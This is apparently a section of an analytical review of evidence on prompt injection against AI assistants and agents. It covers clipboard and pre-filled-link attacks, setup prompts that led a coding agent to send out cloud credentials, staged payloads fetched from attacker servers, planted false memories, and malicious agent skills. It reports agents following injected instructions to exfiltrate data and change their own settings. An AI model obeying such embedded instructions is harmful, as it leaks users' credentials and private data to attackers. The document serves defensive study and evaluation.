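There is very little public evidence of losses. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026), published in May, says that prompt injection has only a handful of confirmed victims so far. That count covers injections by any route, so the number of victims reached through email could be even smaller. Darktrace sells email security, so it would have little reason to understate the threat. The statement is also several months old and predates Barracuda's October sample.

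Losses of this kind would be hard to recognise. In EchoLeak, the assistant's answer didn't mention the email that had caused the leak, and in ShadowLeak the request didn't appear in the customer's own records. If an employee pays a false invoice after reading a misleading summary, the company will probably record it as ordinary payment fraud unless someone examines the original email's code. A low number of confirmed victims is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be for ransomware, which leaves obvious traces, but it isn't evidence that many victims remain hidden.

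Attackers may have had few assistants to target. Bertiger and Wescott wrote that attacks on agents that manage mailboxes were mostly proofs of concept, and they expected few real ones until such agents became normal. These agents may be becoming more common. In a 2026 report by the security company Menlo, which TechRadar quotes, 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email and 27% to their calendars. Ordinary phishing also still works, so criminals who can already fool employees have little reason to learn a less reliable method.

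Mail providers may soon have better data on how often attackers attempt prompt injection. In a notice dated 9 July, Microsoft (2026) announced that its email security service would detect injections aimed at AI assistants and automatically quarantine those detected with high confidence. The service is on by default for customers with certain subscriptions. Counts of quarantined messages could provide this data if analysts read a sample to check what the detector is finding.

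### How disclosure selects the cases

The demonstrations have an advantage over the experiments with simulated assistants because they test real systems. EchoLeak had to get past Microsoft's own classifier, search system, link filter and domain list, with the permissions that customers had given Copilot. A laboratory copy could not have shown that the Teams service would forward the request. Microsoft fixed the flaw, which supports Aim's account that the complete attack path worked.

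These reports can't show how often attacks succeed, because researchers rarely publish their failures. Suppose 20 teams each test a different assistant and two of them find a vulnerability. The public reads two reports and hears nothing about the other 18 products, some of which may be well defended. Even when a project succeeds, researchers usually don't report the drafts that the classifier blocked or the questions that didn't retrieve the email. Ravia describes several obstacles that Aim met, which is more than most reports offer, but doesn't say how many attempts Aim made.

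The researchers' employers also benefit from attention. Aim, Radware, Salt Labs and PromptArmor all work in security, and Ravia's post promotes Aim's product as protection against the type of flaw it describes. This doesn't make the findings false, but it favours reports about famous products, flaws with memorable names and attacks that need no click. An attack on an obscure assistant that succeeds one time in fifty would attract little attention. The desire for publicity also encourages broad conclusions. Ravia wrote that any application that relies on a language model and accepts untrusted input might be vulnerable to similar attacks, but Aim had demonstrated its attack on one product.

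The companies that make assistants have the opposite incentive. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that all three paid researchers who found flaws in their agents but published no security advisories or CVE numbers. A silent fix protects every customer when the flaw is in a service that runs only on the company's servers. But customers ran some of these agents themselves as integrations, and those with older versions may never learn that they need to update. Security scanners won't warn them either, because scanners look for flaws with CVE numbers.

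Researchers often agree to wait for a fix before they publish, as Aim did. As a result, most of the known attack paths no longer work, and less is public about the flaws that can still be exploited.

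## Evidence on users tricked into delivering the injection

When a user is tricked into delivering an injection, the payload arrives with the user's authority. A filter that searches outside content for commands may not check the user's message, and finding a command there would be weak evidence of an attack because users normally give commands in their messages.

Watson and colleagues found that commands to ignore part of the original task succeeded 58% of the time when placed at the end of the prompt and 37% inside a source document, though mostly on older models. They also mention a harmless use of pasted text, in which some teachers hide odd instructions in white lettering in their assignments to catch students who paste the assignment into a chatbot.

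For this channel, the exposure rate is the share of targeted people who submit the text. A low rate can still be dangerous if the agent usually complies. If an attacker sends a prompt to 1,000 programmers, 3% of them run it, and the agent complies 96% of the time, about 29 agents will attempt the theft. The 3% is invented because nearly all the evidence on this channel covers only what happens after someone submits the text.

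### Text altered as the user copies it

The copy-and-paste exploit that Greshake and colleagues cited in 2023 came from *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*, by the software engineer Samoilenko. It showed how a website could add an instruction to whatever a visitor copied from it. A script on the page detected the copying and changed the text on the clipboard. When the visitor pasted the changed text into ChatGPT, the answer included an image one pixel wide. As in EchoLeak, loading the image sent data to the attacker's server, in this case part of the conversation. The instruction could also make ChatGPT add such an image to every later answer in the same chat.

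The attack worked only if the user copied, pasted and sent the text without rereading it. The added words were visible in the input box but would be easy to miss at the end of a long passage. Samoilenko wrote that very few people look carefully at what they paste, but gave no data.

The attack sometimes failed because ChatGPT's answers to the same instruction varied. Samoilenko found it easy to extract the user's previous messages or code but very difficult to extract passwords and API keys. When ChatGPT was slow, the user might also notice the strange address as it appeared. Samoilenko tested the March 2023 version of ChatGPT and gave no success rate.

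Willison (2023), a software developer who wrote about the attack in April, reports that OpenAI began to mitigate it in December of that year. Mitigating the image leak doesn't stop a website from altering copied text. Some of Samoilenko's other examples only made ChatGPT include a link in its answer, and an attacker could use that link for phishing.

In *Prompt-in-Content Attacks*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025) demonstrated similar attacks on popular chat platforms, using instructions hidden in pasted text and uploaded files. The results included biased summaries and invented claims. The researchers blame applications that join the pasted material to the user's request without properly isolating it.

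An agent's question can also lead the user to fetch the payload. *ASPI* (2026) describes a "human relay", in which the agent asks a question and the user looks up the answer in a document, calendar entry or email that an attacker has altered. The user passes on the attacker's instruction along with the answer. For example, if an agent asks which account to pay, the user might copy a whole paragraph from a shared file when only the account number was needed. This is a hypothetical scenario, so it doesn't show how often people would copy the extra text.

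### Prompts that the user cannot read

Greshake and colleagues suggested that attackers could persuade people to try a prompt written in a foreign language. In *Imprompter*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2024) used optimisation to produce a prompt that was even harder to read, a jumble of words and symbols from several scripts.

In their scenario, a job applicant finds the jumble on a prompt-sharing site, where the attacker has advertised it as a way to polish cover letters. The applicant pastes it into LeChat, Mistral's assistant, along with the letter. The answer looks empty because it contains only an invisible image, whose address carried the applicant's personal details to the attacker. The applicant assumes the prompt doesn't work and tries another.

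Fu and colleagues developed the prompts on open models, whose workings they could inspect, and then used them on commercial assistants built on similar models. Their abstract gives a success rate of nearly 80% on LeChat. According to the paper's list of results, the prompt triggered the image every time, and the 80% is the leak's precision, the share of extracted items that were personal details from the conversation, not the share of attempts that worked.

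Fu and colleagues didn't test whether anyone would use such a prompt. Its appearance might put many people off, and their printed example includes a web address and a few English words that could make a careful user suspicious. But people who collect prompts may be used to strange ones that work for reasons nobody has explained. Mistral has since restricted images in LeChat, according to Willison (2024), which blocks the leak but, as with ChatGPT, doesn't stop users from delivering the injection.

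### Links and buttons that fill in the prompt

Most major assistants allow a web address to contain a prompt. This is convenient for bookmarks and shortcuts, but attackers can use it too.

Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant. The victim clicked a link to Microsoft's genuine Copilot site, and the page immediately ran the attacker's prompt using the victim's existing login. The prompt made Copilot fetch further instructions from the attacker's server. The attacker used these in turn to request details such as the user's location and a summary of their last conversation. Closing the tab didn't stop the process. Copilot's safeguard against leaking data covered only the first web request.

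Unlike EchoLeak, Reprompt required the user to click a link but not to ask a question, so exposure was certain once the victim clicked. The usual advice to check where a link leads would have offered little protection, because this link led to Microsoft.

TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) dates Microsoft's patch to January 2026. Despite the headline, Varonis describes its own tests and reports no theft by criminals. Reprompt didn't affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace product, but in June Varonis reported a similar attack on it, called SearchLeak. Taler, of Varonis, writes that one click could expose emails, meeting details, company files and login codes. SearchLeak needed two conventional web flaws as well as the pre-filled prompt.

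On Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, a link could fill in a prompt, but the user still had to send it. Oasis Security (2026) found that the link could also contain hidden instructions, so users could not reliably detect an injection by reading the prompt first. When Oasis published its report, Anthropic had fixed the injection problem and was still working on the other flaws Oasis had found.

Ordinary companies have used the same feature for marketing. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported finding 50 distinct prompts in AI-related links that it had seen in email over 60 days. The prompts came from 31 real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one of the businesses sold security products. The prompts typically sat behind "Summarize with AI" buttons or share links. They contained instructions for the assistant to summarise a page and remember the company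 as a trusted source, which could influence the assistant's answers in later sessions.

The figure of 50 is a count of different prompts, not of emails, clicks or people. One prompt might have appeared in a single message or in thousands, and Microsoft doesn't give the total number of links it examined. The search covered email, but the buttons are on websites, so it would have missed any company whose links nobody had emailed, and the true number of companies is probably higher. Free tools, including a software package with ready-made code for the buttons, make the technique easy to adopt.

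There is much less evidence that the prompts worked. In a Microsoft demonstration, an assistant listed a fictional website as a trusted source among its stored memories. But Microsoft writes that success varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in Copilot. Its examples of serious harm are hypothetical, such as a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier.

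Microsoft also published search queries that its customers can use to find such links and see who clicked them. These could eventually provide the missing figures, but someone would have to read the matches because the queries look for words such as "cite" and "future", which also appear in innocent prompts.

### Links that an AI browser treats as instructions

Atlas is OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Atlas Omnibox Is Vulnerable to Jailbreaks* explains that a conventional browser's address bar accepts web addresses and search terms, while Atlas's accepts web addresses and instructions for the agent. A conventional browser that receives a faulty address may search for it, which is usually harmless, but Atlas could treat the text as an instruction.

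*OpenAI Atlas Omnibox Prompt Injection* (Jordà, 2025) showed how an attacker could trick a user into pasting an injection into Atlas's address bar, perhaps by putting a "Copy link" button on a malicious page. The text began like a web address but contained a deliberate error and an instruction. Atlas couldn't read it as an address, so it gave the whole text to the agent as the user's request.

In the demonstration, the agent opened the website of NeuralTrust, the security company that found the flaw. A working link would have done the same, so the test proves that Atlas treated a faulty address as an instruction, but not that the agent would have done anything harmful. Jordà also suggests that an attacker could make the agent delete files from the user's Google Drive, but doesn't demonstrate it. NeuralTrust published the flaw on the day it found it, and Jordà's article reports no fix. Jordà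 recommends that the browser reject a faulty address instead of treating it as a prompt, and that users choose explicitly between visiting a page and asking the agent.

### Setup instructions for coding agents

Coding agents often run on a programmer's own computer, where they can read files and execute commands. Programmers are used to copying setup instructions without studying them closely, so an attacker can plausibly present an injection as setup instructions.

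Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal security exercise from February 2026. A researcher emailed an employee what looked like a colleague's request to run a prompt in Claude Code. The prompt read like routine setup instructions, but it included an instruction to read the employee's login credentials for Amazon's cloud service and send them to an outside server. The employee ran it. When Anthropic tried the same prompt 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

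With only 25 runs, the true compliance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to nearly 100%. Even 80% is far above the rates Anthropic gives for Claude Opus 4.7 on a prompt injection benchmark, where attacks succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5% to 6% after 100 attempts that adapted to the model. The delivery channel may not explain the whole gap, because the attacks were different and Anthropic doesn't name the model in the exercise. But Anthropic's own explanation is that its model-level defences depend partly on whether the user wanted an action, and here the instruction came from the user.

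The exercise provides much less evidence about people. One employee of an AI company fell for the email, but Anthropic doesn't report how many employees received it. The company concluded that the only dependable protection was controls outside the model that block the outgoing request and keep the agent away from the credentials.

Employees then discussed the prompt in Anthropic's internal Slack, and one of them pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. An agent could therefore have retrieved the prompt on its own, although it was written for a user to deliver. The team added a distinctive marker to the discussion so that they would notice if an agent picked it up.

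A user can also give an agent setup instructions without pasting them, by asking it to install a project. The agent finds the payload by passive retrieval, but it has the user's permission to follow the file. Kao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *You Told Me to Do It*, added payloads to README files from 500 real projects and tested an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, now an old model. The agent sent private data to the researchers' server in up to 85% of runs. In a smaller test with the payload in the README itself, a command to copy the file to another computer worked in six of seven runs, while an instruction to email it worked in one of seven. Kao and colleagues suggest that the agent treated email as riskier, although both actions gave the attacker the same file.

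### Whether people inspect what they submit

Very few studies with human participants have tested whether people notice injected instructions. Kao and colleagues ran the most direct one, with 15 participants aged 23 to 30 from a European university, all of whom had used README files before. Each participant reviewed three files and marked any sentences that needed clarifying, revising or removing. The researchers did not mention security, to see what people would notice during an ordinary review.

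Nobody identified the injected instruction as suspicious in any of the 45 reviews. In 53.3%, the participant didn't comment on it. In 40%, the only relevant comments were about grammar or awkward wording, which suggests that some participants noticed the sentence but not the danger. In the remaining 6.6% (three reviews), the participant had a vague sense that something was wrong but didn't connect it with the injection.

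Kao and colleagues conclude that people cannot detect such instructions under these conditions, but 15 participants are too few to support that conclusion. Even if 18% of similar people would spot the attack in at least one of three files, about one in twenty groups of 15 would include nobody who did (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05). Participants might also have been more careful if they had been about to run the instructions on their own computers. The study had no comparison group that looked for security problems, so its results can't be used to estimate how much a warning would help.

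Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests, and it believes that people pay less attention as the requests accumulate. But this figure doesn't measure how often users make mistakes. Most of the requests were presumably for harmless actions that the user wanted, so even a very careful person might approve nearly all of them. A better measure would be how often people approve a harmful request that appears among many harmless ones.

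Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often while it was working. They may be supervising it differently rather than less. Interrupting would help if an agent spent several minutes doing something odd, but probably not if it sent a password in a single step.

Research on ordinary phishing provides some indirect evidence. Phishing exercises measure how many people click a link in a deceptive email, the same action Reprompt required, so it is reasonable to expect that some recipients would have clicked. The share can't be estimated from these exercises, because click rates depend on the pretext and the recipients, and a link to a genuine Microsoft site may look safer than the links in a typical exercise. The exercises are even less informative about attacks in which the user must paste a prompt, since pasting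 takes more effort and gives the user more time to become suspicious.

The closest parallel to pasting an injected prompt is ClickFix, an attack in which a fake error message or security check persuades people to paste a command into their own computer and run it. Criminals have used it widely since 2024. Its success shows that some people will run text they don't understand if a web page gives them a plausible reason. ClickFix victims see a technical command, but a prompt is often in plain language, which could make a request for credentials easier to spot or make the whole text seem harmless. Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* states that most users don't think of an AI chat as something an attacker could use, which is a reason to expect the second outcome.

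### Who is responsible for checking

Software companies often exclude social engineering, the deception of people, from the programmes researchers use to report flaws. Under the same rule for prompt injection, a user who pastes a malicious prompt would have made a mistake, and the product would have worked correctly. Clear public examples of an AI company rejecting a report for this reason are hard to find.

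*The red team tradecraft behind hard-to-detect AI phishing*, by derivai, describes a project folder that ran a program as soon as a user opened it in Claude Code. This case is weak evidence because the program ran without the model following any instruction, so it was not a prompt injection. Anthropic marked the report "Informative/Duplicate", though "Duplicate" may only mean that somebody else had already reported the flaw. Anthropic has separately described fixing three flaws in which Claude Code ran code before the user had agreed to trust a folder.

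Anthropic makes the best case for the companies in its account of the phishing exercise, arguing that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same thing. An assistant is useful because it does what its user asks, including things whose purpose it can't see. Programmers often have legitimate reasons to read credentials or send data to a server, so a model that refused such requests whenever an attacker might have written them would obstruct a lot of honest work. Samoilenko, who found the clipboard attack, agreed that users are responsible for checking what they paste.

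The comparison between the agent and a contractor is plausible but untested. A contractor might well ask why a setup guide needs a copy of someone's credentials, and the agent could have asked too.

The researchers' best argument is that people can check only what the product shows them. Samoilenko wanted the clipboard attack mitigated, even though the user bears responsibility, because the trick was so easy. Varonis advises companies to treat web addresses and pre-filled prompts as untrusted input, even when they arrive through the user's session. Jordà objects that Atlas switched from visiting an address to obeying an instruction without telling the user. Varonis, Oasis and NeuralTrust sell security services, but this doesn't weaken the argument about what users could see.

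The cases differ a great deal in this respect.

| Product | User's last action | What the user could see first | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, altered clipboard | Send the pasted text | The full text, if they reread it | OpenAI began mitigating the image leak |
| LeChat, unreadable prompt | Send the pasted text | A jumble they couldn't interpret | Mistral restricted images |
| Copilot Personal, pre-filled link | Click | A long web address containing the prompt | Microsoft patched the flaw |
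| Claude.ai, pre-filled link | Send the prompt in the box | The prompt, but not the hidden instructions | Anthropic fixed the injection |
| Atlas, faulty address | Enter the pasted text | Text that resembled a link | No fix reported at publication |
| Claude Code, setup prompt | Run the pasted prompt | Every instruction, in plain language | Anthropic recommends limits on network and file access |

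The researchers' argument is strongest for the links and the address bar. Copilot ran the prompt before the user could read it in the chat, and Atlas gave no sign that it would treat a link as a command. The companies could fix both problems without making their assistants less likely to follow instructions, for example by showing the full prompt and waiting for the user to send it. Microsoft's advice to hover over a link before clicking is a poor substitute, because few people can easily read a prompt encoded in a web address.

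The companies' argument is strongest for the setup prompt, where the employee could have read every line. Showing the text more clearly would not have helped someone who trusted the sender and didn't read it. Anthropic still recommends limiting what the agent can read and where it can send data, so that one person's mistake is not enough to lose the credentials.

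## Evidence on payloads delivered in stages

The link in the Reprompt attack contained only the first instructions, and Copilot fetched the rest from the attacker's server. When a payload is split this way, the first part can be short enough to fit in a web address or a code comment, and it can request something as ordinary as a search. The second part can be long and explicit, because the user never sees it and a filter that checks only the first page will miss it. The attacker can also change the second part later, for instance to target a different file, without editing the page or email that carries the first.

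Delivering a payload in stages gives an attack more ways to fail. The model may not make the second request, the network may block it, or the second source may be gone. EchoLeak avoided these risks by carrying its whole payload in one email.

An example with invented probabilities shows when splitting pays off. A company's filter checks every page an agent opens. It misses a long, complete payload 20% of the time, and the model follows the payload in half of the runs where it arrives, so the attack succeeds in 0.20 × 0.50 = 10% of runs. If the attacker splits the payload, the filter misses the short first part 80% of the time. The model then requests the second part in 60% of those runs, the request gets through 70% of the time, and the model follows what it receives half the time:

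0.80 × 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.168

The split payload succeeds in about 17% of runs, because its better chance of passing the filter outweighs the risk of failure in the two extra steps. If the company allows the agent to contact only approved websites, and the request gets through 10% of the time instead of 70%, the success rate drops to 2.4%. If the company instead filters the second part as strictly as a complete payload, the rate drops to 3.4%. Splitting therefore helps the attacker mainly when the agent can reach the second source freely and nobody checks what it retrieves.

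An instruction that waits for a trigger can also lose its effect before the trigger appears. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEAL*, tested this with a malicious tool posing as a translator, whose description told the model to call it whenever a certain piece of corrupted text appeared. The description stayed in the context throughout a 20-round task. The researchers inserted the corrupted text at one point between the 2nd and 20th rounds and ran the test 20 times for each position. Qwen-2.5-7B failed to call the tool from the start. Qwen-2.5-72B sometimes called it in early rounds, but the attack's success rate soon fell to nearly zero.

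The smaller model could still carry out the instruction. When the researchers started its reasoning for it with a few words about the corrupted text, it called the tool about 90% of the time, even in late rounds. It apparently had trouble connecting the text with an instruction it had received much earlier. Both models date from 2024, and Zhou and colleagues went on to design a longer-lasting attack, so a long task doesn't reliably protect an agent.

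### Fetching the rest of the payload

Greshake and colleagues demonstrated a two-part payload in 2023 using their mock search application. When a user asked about Albert Einstein, the assistant retrieved a prepared copy of a Wikipedia page. A comment in the page's markup, invisible to ordinary readers, contained an instruction to search for a particular keyword. That search returned the main payload, which could be as long and conspicuous as the attacker wanted.

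The first part could also contain a web address, if the assistant can open one. An address leads straight to the attacker's server but gives a filter something specific to check. A keyword looks more innocent but works only if the search engine has indexed the attacker's page.

The demonstration showed that a model would take the second step without the user asking it to. It couldn't show how often the whole sequence would work on the real web, where a Wikipedia editor might delete the comment first.

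In the remote-control demonstration, the assistant ran on GPT-4 and was already following the attacker's instructions when the test began. Before answering the user, it fetched new commands from a mock server. It then replied in a pirate accent as instructed, a harmless stand-in for other changes an attacker could make. If an assistant fetches commands with every request, the attacker keeps access to it and can change its behaviour from day to day.

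The security researcher Johann Rehberger achieved something similar with ChatGPT in October 2024. According to *The Promptware Kill Chain*, a web page planted instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory that made it repeatedly fetch updated commands from GitHub issues. The target was a real product rather than a mock application, and GitHub is a site that many companies have good reason to allow.

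### Encoded text and images

A payload can also arrive complete but encoded. Greshake and colleagues tested this on Bing Chat with a page that contained an encoded string and a short instruction to decode it. Bing Chat decoded the string and followed the instructions inside, although nothing in the readable text told it to. This method needs no second source, so a network block can't stop it.

Encoded text is hard to filter with another model. A simple model may be hard to manipulate but unable to decode the string, while a model that can decode it might follow the hidden instructions. In 2023 a filter could at least look for the instruction to decode the text, because Bing Chat needed one. Greshake and colleagues expected later models to decode such text without being asked.

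Manus, a commercial agent, ran a disguised instruction in 2026, which shows that this method can still work. But encoding can also make an attack less likely to succeed, as most disguises did in Rall and colleagues' tests.

There is less early evidence on images. Greshake and colleagues had no access to the version of GPT-4 that accepted images, so they tried to change the behaviour of small open models and had some success. By October 2023, others had shown that text hidden in an image could manipulate GPT-4's answers. A filter that checks only text would miss such an instruction, whether it is complete or sends the model to another source.

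### Storing a payload for a later session

In the 2023 mock application, an injection made the assistant save part of the payload in its notes. After a reset, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory. It then retrieved the payload and followed it again. The second stage depended on that request, but many assistants now consult their memory automatically.

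Pulipaka and colleagues tested this kind of delayed attack in May 2026. The attacker controls a document that the user shares with an assistant, and hidden text in the document makes the assistant store a false memory about the user. In one example, the false memory is that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. The marketing buttons described earlier also plant memories, but their text arrives in the user's own message.

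The researchers measured whether the assistant stored the planted memory, whether a later session recalled it, and whether the model then used it. To test the first step, they made 700 pairs, each consisting of a document and an attacker's goal. In 500 pairs the goal was to influence the assistant's conversation, for example towards a brand or a political view, and in the other 200 it was to make an agent act. For the later steps they used 200 goals of each kind. Half the later requests were on the same subject as the planted memory, and half were unrelated.

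The tests covered GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. When the assistant controlled its own memory, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the conversational memories and 91.5% of those meant to cause actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2% and 6.5%. An automated search wrote the attack text and revised it after failures. A simpler attack, disguised as a user review, worked less than 5% of the time on both GPT models and never on Claude, but 79% of the time on DeepSeek for conversational goals.

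Some products use a separate program to decide what to remember. This setup usually made a false claim less likely to be stored, because the assistant first had to repeat the claim in its answer and the program then had to save it. GPT-5.5's rates fell to 75.0% and 46.5%.

The main recall test used a second model, called the manager, to read all the stored memories and select the relevant ones. It selected the planted conversational memories 90% to 95% of the time when the user's request was related to them and 3% to 8% of the time when it was not. Once a planted memory was in the context, models used it for 42% (GPT-5.4) to 85% (DeepSeek) of related requests and 0% to 6% of unrelated ones.

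The next table shows the share of attempts that passed all three steps for each of the five models with combined results. Each figure covers about 100 goals.

| Model | Conversation, related request (%) | Conversation, unrelated (%) | Agent action, related request (%) | Agent action, unrelated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 41.0 | 1.0 | 63.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.0 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
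| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.9 | 0.0 | 60.0 | 5.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.0 | 1.0 | 66.0 | 3.0 |

The highest figure, for Gemini, is the product of storage, recall and use:

0.920 × 0.967 × 0.831 ≈ 0.739

The 92.0% storage rate is close to Gemini's 88.6% when it controlled its own memory, and far above its 54.2% when a separate program did the storing. The 73.9% figure therefore seems to apply to a system in which the assistant writes its own memories and another model selects them. With the 54.2% storage rate, the product would be about 44% instead of 73.9%.

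Claude's rate for agent actions was 3% because it stored only three of the 100 false memories that were later followed by a related request. The manager recalled all three, and Claude acted on them. When the researchers supplied such memories directly, Claude acted on 60% of them. Its resistance to storing false memories would therefore offer little protection if one got in by another route.

The method of recall matters most for unrelated requests. ChatGPT and OpenClaw commonly put every memory into the context. In a test of that design, the attack success rate on unrelated requests reached 5% for conversational goals and 11% for agent actions. A third design used embeddings to pick the 15 most similar memories from a set of 40 to 60. For unrelated conversational requests, it selected the planted memory 34% to 44% of the time, not much more than the 25% to 38% expected by chance. But it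 selected planted memories about agent actions at least 98% of the time, even when it returned only five memories. Pulipaka and colleagues think this is because requests to an agent and the attacker's operational goals use similar wording.

They estimate that this third design could succeed on up to 27.5% of unrelated agent requests. The estimate is weak because its assumed rate of use comes from only 12 recalled memories, five of which Gemini acted on. When every memory was in the context, the measured success rate for the same model was 7%.

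All these rates apply to a single later session. A stored memory, like an indexed email, can be retrieved again with each related request, so an attacker has more chances to succeed if the memory concerns a subject the user returns to often.

Pulipaka and colleagues also checked whether real products would store the memories. ChatGPT and Claude each stored 24 of 25, and Kimi stored 22. The researchers tested only attacks that had already succeeded, so the results show that the problem exists outside the laboratory but don't give a general success rate. The check also covered only the storage step.

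### Thirty-six cases and the stages of malware

*The Promptware Kill Chain* compares prompt injections to malware that works in stages. A kill chain lists the steps of an attack so that defenders can find places to interrupt it. The paper's chain has seven stages: initial access, when the text enters the context; privilege escalation, when the model stops following its safety rules; reconnaissance, when it searches for useful data and tools; persistence; command and control, when it keeps fetching new instructions; lateral movement to other users or systems; and the final harmful action. Attackers can skip or combine stages, and the paper presents the list as an aid to thinking rather than a strict classification.

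The paper applies this list to 36 cases from February 2023 to January 2026. None of the three cases from 2023 reached four stages, compared with seven of 12 from 2024 and 15 of 21 from 2025 onward. That makes 22 in total, although the abstract gives 21. No case had more than five stages. Only Reprompt and Rehberger's attack on ChatGPT's memory achieved command and control through prompts alone.

Nearly all the cases are demonstrations. The paper doesn't separate demonstrations from attacks by criminals, but according to its references, 35 of the 36 cases came from researchers, security companies or other people testing a product, 12 of them from Rehberger. The exception is Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet and lost $47,000 in November 2024 in a public game where players paid for the chance to talk it into releasing the money. The references also mention a documented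 cryptocurrency theft in connection with hidden text and ChatGPT's search tool, but the paper's analysis of that case lists only manipulated output.

The growing number of stages is weak evidence about how criminals behave, because it partly reflects what a small group of researchers chose to demonstrate and partly how the paper counts stages. EchoLeak has four stages because the paper counts an email waiting in a mailbox as persistence. A web page can wait for a search engine in much the same way, but the paper doesn't count this as persistence in the 2023 attacks through web pages.

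The techniques are also older than the trend suggests. Greshake and colleagues had demonstrated stored payloads, remote control and self-spreading emails in their mock application, yet the paper lists no 2023 case with any of these features. The list does include Cohen and colleagues' email worm, which they tested on an assistant they had built themselves, so a rule excluding mock applications would not explain the omission. The trend more likely arose because commercial assistants gained memory, more tools and access to private accounts, which gave researchers more stages to demonstrate.

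### Add-ons that bring in the real payload

The best evidence of criminals using staged payloads comes from skills, which are agent add-ons that contain instructions and often scripts. For *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from public registries and sharing sites. In 86.3% of them, the instructions listed a fake prerequisite for the agent to install first. The skill could look like ordinary setup notes, while the malware was stored elsewhere.

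These numbers count the skills attackers published, not the attackers. Two accounts published 81% of the 703 skills. The malware-scanning service VirusTotal (2026) likewise found 314 malicious skills from a single user of ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw skills.

A skill is harder to inspect when its payload is stored outside the package. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a skill that posed as ClawHub's own command-line tool and kept all its malicious logic elsewhere. Nearly 100 people or agents had installed it, but an installation doesn't prove that the payload ran.

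In campaigns that Unit 42 describes, skills sent agents to a page on a public text-sharing site, where attackers could replace the malicious instructions without editing the skill. ClawHub introduced automatic screening after the first reports in February 2026, but Unit 42 still found five malicious skills available there between February and May. Two posed as assistants for traders and used the same redirect to install software that steals data from Macs. ClawHub's audit passed one of them and gave no verdict on the other.

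Another of the five, money-radar, used no malware. It offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. Each time someone used it, the agent first downloaded a list of about 60 products, which it was instructed to recommend with links that earned a commission. The publisher could change the advice given by every installed copy by editing the list. This is the closest real case to the 2023 remote-control demonstration, but the publisher could change only the recommendations and links, not issue arbitrary commands.

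A publisher can also replace the add-on itself. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that attackers copied existing skills on the registry skills.sh, waited until people had installed the copies, and then added instructions to steal login keys and other credentials. One family of skills reached 1.7 million installations, but that figure counts repeated installations by the same user and may include many from before the change. Zenity Labs, the security company that found the campaign, couldn't say how many people it affected.

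How quickly such a change spreads depends on the type of add-on. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) explains that skills are usually static files, so an installed copy stays the same until someone updates it. Many Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers are set to fetch the latest version each time the agent loads them, so a malicious update can reach existing users without their doing anything.

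Most malicious tool servers seem to be malicious from the start. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* describes an Ox Security study in which 82% were malicious in the first version observed. The study ran only from July to October 2026, so some could have had earlier, harmless versions. Ox also reports that 67% of the servers ran on the publisher's own infrastructure, where outsiders can't verify the code. Harmful updates there could go unnoticed, making them look rarer than they are.

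Live control of an agent also appears to be rare. Of the 82 hidden malicious skills in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), 34 were malicious installers, and only three connected the agent to an outside command server or opened a remote tunnel. Once an installer has put ordinary malware on a computer, the attacker has little need to keep directing the agent.

An injection can outlast its original task. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes a file found on a customer's computer that year. The file targeted OpenAI's Codex and was named AGENTS.md, the usual name for a project's instructions to coding agents. If Codex followed the file, it first changed its own settings and then installed a malicious package. The changed settings applied to the whole computer, so every later Codex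 session would run the attacker's command, whichever project the user opened.

Forever Security stopped the attack on its customer's computer and then tested the file, mostly with a harmless program in place of the malware. Codex followed the instructions in more than 90% of attempts. A different file, written to make Claude Code redirect its traffic to the researchers' server, worked about half the time. Both rates apply only once the file is in a folder where the agent will read it, and nobody knew how the original had got there. The original file was also long, and the researchers found that Codex refused a short request to install the package, so a brief first stage isn't always the best choice for an attacker.

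### What the malware comparison explains

Many malicious skills are close to ordinary malware. Guo and colleagues found a script in one skill that matched code from an older malicious Python package except for the address of the attacker's server. The fake prerequisites work like phishing emails that ask someone to install an urgent update, but they target the agent instead of a person.

Researchers disagree about whether such a skill is a prompt injection. Guo and colleagues say injections were nearly absent from their 703 skills, but they also use a fake prerequisite as an example of an injection. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) separates downloading and running outside code from manipulating the agent with instructions. Ox found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 26% of the skills it flagged. Under the definition used here, a fake prerequisite is an injection if it makes the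 agent install something its user didn't ask for, while the installed program is ordinary malware.

The comparison is most useful for working out what remains after an attack. Deleting the AGENTS.md file would not restore the settings that Codex had changed. Unit 42 describes skills that scheduled a recurring job on the computer, which kept the attacker connected after the user removed the skills. An investigator who thinks of an injection as one bad answer might check only the page or file that carried it and miss persistent changes to settings, scheduled jobs and stored memories.

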